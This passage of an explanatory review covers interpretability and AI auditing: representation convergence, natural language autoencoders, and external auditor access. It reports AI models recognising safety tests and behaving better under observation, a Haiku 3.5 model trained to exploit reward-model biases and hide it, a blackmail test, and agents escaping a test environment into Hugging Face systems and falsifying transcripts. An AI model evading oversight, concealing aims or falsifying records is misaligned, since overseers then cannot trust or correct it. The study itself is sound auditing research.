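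The post argues that this is feasible because many parts of an advanced system would need access to the same concepts, so the system would have to store them in a consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could read all the concepts at once. The post also cites contrary evidence from language models. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its descriptions of the tower reflected the change, but it did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. The post suggests that a unified world-model may appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers may not yet have recognised it.

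Even a perfectly readable world-model might lack the concept that people want. The post notes that people can be grouped by country, profession or political movement, and that these hierarchies can't be derived from one another. A lattice can include all of them, but a commenter objects that a network may learn only some, depending on its training. Another commenter lists three requirements for a given concept: a natural abstraction has to exist, the network has to learn it accurately, and people have to be able to understand it.

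Another objection is that two agents with the same ontology can have very different aims. The post's author agrees, and replies that the proposal never assumed otherwise. Knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want paperclips, and the readable world-model is only meant to give developers concepts they can refer to when specifying a goal. This answers the objection for developers building a system, but an auditor judging a finished one still can't determine its aims from its ontology alone. Two driving systems could have identical ontologies of the street, both representing pedestrians perfectly, while one brakes for pedestrians and the other weighs their safety against arriving late.

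*Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a way to build a model that contains no neural networks. A program would search for the shortest description of a large body of data in a language people can read, such as Python. A neural network's description is long because it has to list every parameter, so the shortest description should instead be a chain of simple definitions, each built on earlier ones. Commenters doubted that this is achievable without a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs from examples. One also argued that only an agent with interests can decide which of the endless facts about the world are worth modelling. The method would produce a new model, so it wouldn't help with auditing an existing network.

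### Do networks actually converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. For each picture and its caption, they checked how many of the nearest other pictures in a vision model matched the nearest other captions in a language model. Their main evidence was that this overlap grew as the models became more capable.

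Large networks can score higher on such comparisons by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for this by pairing pictures with the wrong captions many times and using the results to set a threshold c that chance alone rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

(observed score − c) / (highest possible score − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. With an observed score of 0.30, a threshold of 0.20 and a maximum of 1, it is 0.125. After this correction, the apparent convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare all inputs at once. Models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart these are.

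*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since a list of neighbours describes relations and the global measures involve distances. It also found growing agreement on a global structure, the minimum spanning tree, which links all inputs with the least total length. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that this agreement adds little to the agreement on neighbours, because about 88% of the links shared by a vision model's tree and a language model's tree join an input to its nearest neighbour.

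Shi and colleagues also question the correction. The earlier studies compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The highest score expected by chance depends on how many directions the activations vary along, so correcting for it can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so it remains unclear whether networks converge globally.

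The number of inputs also affects how much two models agree. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of an ambulance might be assorted emergency vehicles. Among a million, they might be ten ambulances of the same make seen from the same angle, and two models that agree on the broader grouping could easily disagree on these. An earlier study found that agreement collapses on larger collections, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this effect.

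Agreement on close neighbours supports the lowest branches of an extracted hierarchy, such as those that place ambulances next to fire engines. The upper branches depend on longer distances, where the evidence is disputed. All of these experiments compare models with other models, not with people. Two networks could agree completely about which things are likely to enter the lane in the next two seconds, even though people have no word for that category.

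## Using extracted structure in an audit

People can describe a concept in a sentence even if they have no word for it, such as "anything likely to enter the lane within two seconds". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has built a tool that writes such descriptions of activations, and its auditors now read them before the company releases a model.

### Activations in plain English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the tool. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rewrites an activation in another form and then tries to recover the original, but the other form is English text. It has two halves, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

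- The **verbaliser** receives a single activation in the place where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The **reconstructor** sees only the description and computes an activation from it.

A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of a text, and first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these summaries. In the second and main phase, training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variation in activations after the first phase and 60–80% after the second.

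The reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first phase, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The two halves could also develop a private code that looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

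### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation the model switched to Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the user's first plausible clue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the switch. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data.

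In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. Words about deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoders supported the first part of this account.

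An auditor can also edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor and use the difference as a steering vector. In one test, the instructions to Opus 4.6 stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. Since the edit doesn't mention odd numbers, this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

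### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition by describing the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

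The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they tested the measure by changing the circumstances. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. The measure therefore seems to track the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but its absolute values mean little. If each description independently had a 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware.

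The measure can also underestimate a model's awareness of being tested. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. If a model's remark about being tested takes up 1% of a long answer, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it 60% of the time. Sampling more tokens would solve only part of this problem, because even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks did not mention a test.

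### An audit with a known answer

Researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden aim, so an auditor's conclusions about it can be checked. They first trained it on text about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of the reward models used in training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI agent different sets of tools and asked it to find the root cause of this behaviour.

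With the new tool, agents could find the cause without access to the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't help because they had features for individual biases but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. But agents did well without looking inside the model when they could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented study.

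The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it inherited what that model had learned about the invented study. This makes it hard to tell whether its descriptions came from the activation or from its own training. An auditor could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from the original Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned biased reward models, the auditor should discount those descriptions. The choice of layer also mattered, since a verbaliser trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the idea that connects them.

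### Plausible but false

Natural language autoencoders often invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. More training didn't make such errors less frequent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' statements about general themes are more reliable than their specific ones, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

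An auditor can check statements about the text by looking at the text, but statements about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was computing something about dogs.

A model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it. The amount of text needed is a more immediate limit. At 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

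### Two laboratories change course

Natural language autoencoders are useful even though they don't explain how a network computes its answers. Two leading interpretability teams have recently moved towards work that is useful without such an explanation. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that a nearly complete account of a network still seems far off, while partial understanding has already proved useful. They now choose a safety problem first, then a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods before more sophisticated ones.

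The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it was good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. The DeepMind team also admits that it spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations without knowing what a better score would mean.

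Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully and now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. This lowers their monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", and its written reasoning may not be enough to show this.

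Others think the ambitious programme deserves to continue. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that scientific breakthroughs rarely come from people who ask in advance what their work will be good for, and imagines Newton or Darwin having to justify theirs that way. Nanda and colleagues partly agree and say that some of the field should do such research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers have to beat simple methods on practical tasks, they will keep whatever scores well and abandon work that leads to understanding. The post thinks natural language autoencoders fall short because their descriptions can't be traced to parts of the activation and may be invented.

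Cammarata makes the most optimistic case, reporting that most neurons are legible even in models with up to trillions of parameters. He wants AI agents to run large-scale experiments on neurons and circuits. OpenAI seems interested. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company discussed buying or working with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether these techniques work on models with secret architectures.

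In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for "robust guarantees". An auditor can explain a single incident without such guarantees, but proving a property of a network requires much of the understanding that the two teams no longer pursue as their main goal.

### What a formal ontology would add

The first possible benefit is an **automatic consistency check**. A verbaliser may describe the same user as a native Russian speaker at one token and a native Spanish speaker at another. A reasoner can't detect a conflict in free text, so someone would first have to turn the descriptions into facts and add an axiom specifying whether a person can have two native languages. A language model could do this translation, but its mistakes would be hard to distinguish from contradictions in the model under study.

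An auditor may find it easier to start with a tool that produces single words. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve on in *Circuits Updates*, lists words for the concepts a model represents at a given layer. The auditor could match these words with terms in an ontology.

Making the descriptions consistent could also discard information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions to remove contradictory statements, reconstruction became much worse. Part of the loss may come from having less text. But an activation might represent two incompatible guesses about a user, in which case an auditor should record both.

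Researchers have demonstrated logical checks of this kind only on much smaller networks. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used a reasoner to justify the outputs of their train classifiers, and Schwalbe and colleagues used a rule about body parts to find people that a detector missed. The published account of the Opus 4.6 audit doesn't mention a reasoner.

An auditor could also use an ontology to **compare versions** of a network. Suppose an axiom has 3 violations in 3,000 pictures with the old camera software and 12 in 3,000 with the new. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, so it deserves a closer look. But an auditor who compared 1,000 axioms would expect dozens of such differences by chance. Each version also needs its own probes, which are another source of error. To measure this error, the auditor could train the old version's probes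 twice and count how many axioms appear to change even though the network is the same.

Such comparisons have only begun for language models. The Transformer Circuits Thread published a preliminary note in 2025 on using crosscoders to compare models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a natural language autoencoder trained for one version of a model seems to work on closely related versions, but they did not study this carefully, and neither approach compares axioms.

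The third benefit, a **shared vocabulary**, might be the easiest to achieve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trouble deciding which descriptions count as evidence that a model suspects it is being tested. "This is a safety evaluation context" counts, but "Indian chemistry exam format" doesn't, because it only describes the style of the question. They also measured awareness in 50 ordinary coding conversations and found it in two, both about designing evaluations. An ontology could make the distinction explicit by having separate terms for a conversation about tests and a model's belief that it is being tested. Other auditors could then use the same terms, much as hospitals share SNOMED's.

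In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes a different way to make findings precise. The research organisation Transluce plans to train a model that takes a question about another model, such as whether that model has an aim it wouldn't admit to, and turns it into a criterion people can test. This could be quicker than writing an ontology, but two auditors might get different criteria for the same question, which would make their findings hard to compare.

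### An invented finding

The following finding about the camera system is invented. It shows what an auditor could report about a single axiom.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the network represents an object as an ambulance, its output is "priority vehicle" (Ambulance ⊑ PriorityVehicle) |
| Concept mapping | "Ambulance" is a linear probe with a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance. It found 3,000 of 3,090 ambulances in new pictures and wrongly flagged 14 of 1,000 white vans. "PriorityVehicle" is the network's own output |
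| Layer | 12 of 16, chosen on training pictures |
| Causal test | Giving a van an ambulance's score changed the output to "priority vehicle" in 368 of 400 pairs. An equally large change in a random direction did so in 11 of 400. Giving an ambulance a van's score removed the output in 212 of 400 |
| Violation rate | 4 of the 3,000 detected ambulances (0.13%), and at most 0.31% with 95% confidence |
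| Scope | Software version 4.2, separate daytime scenes in dry weather, ambulances from six countries |

The upper bound is 0.31% because, at that violation rate, four or fewer violations would occur only 5% of the time. It does not cover the 90 ambulances that the probe missed. The causal test suggests that the network uses the concept, but removing it worked much less often than adding it. The network may have a second route to the same output, perhaps through the flashing lights, and the auditor should test for that next.

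In this format, the finding about Russian answers would become the claim that Opus 4.6 represents a user's supposed native language before switching to it. The researchers identified this concept by searching the descriptions for names of languages, and they observed the pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. Even if these were a random sample, five cases without an exception would only show that the violation rate is probably below 45%, and the auditors had picked them because the model switched languages. The finding is still convincing because the auditors used it to predict a fault in the training data and then found the fault. An audit format should allow for such evidence.

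### What an outside auditor needs

Anthropic examined its own model. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that when a product team examines its own work, "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word than "audit". Independent auditors have fewer conflicts of interest, but they depend on the developer for access. How much they need varies with the task:

| Task | Access required |
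|---|---|
| Learn rules by questioning the model | Permission to run it many times |
| Train probes or a sparse autoencoder | Activations for inputs the auditor chooses |
| Test whether the model uses a concept | A way to change activations during a run |
| Train a natural language autoencoder, or prove a property | The weights |
| Confirm that training caused a behaviour | The training data |

A developer worried about theft could run the auditor's programs on its own computers and return only the results. The auditor would then need assurance that the developer had run them on the model it sells. For models with public weights, outsiders can already do much of this themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, lets people try natural language autoencoders for such models and submit their own.

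A recent incident shows how little access investigators may get. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report. Henry acknowledges that existing tools might have worked poorly on such long and complicated activity.

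The EU's AI Act lets some outsiders request access to models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. Developers of high-risk systems must document each system's general logic and main design choices. If an independent body has to certify such a system, it can request the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking it have proved insufficient. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, developers assess their own systems, so no independent body is involved.

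An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Even then, the duties would mostly not apply to the camera system, because the Act leaves cars to the rules for approving vehicles. None of these provisions requires a developer to identify a model's concepts or explain its activations. An outside auditor who wants to study them will usually need the developer's agreement.
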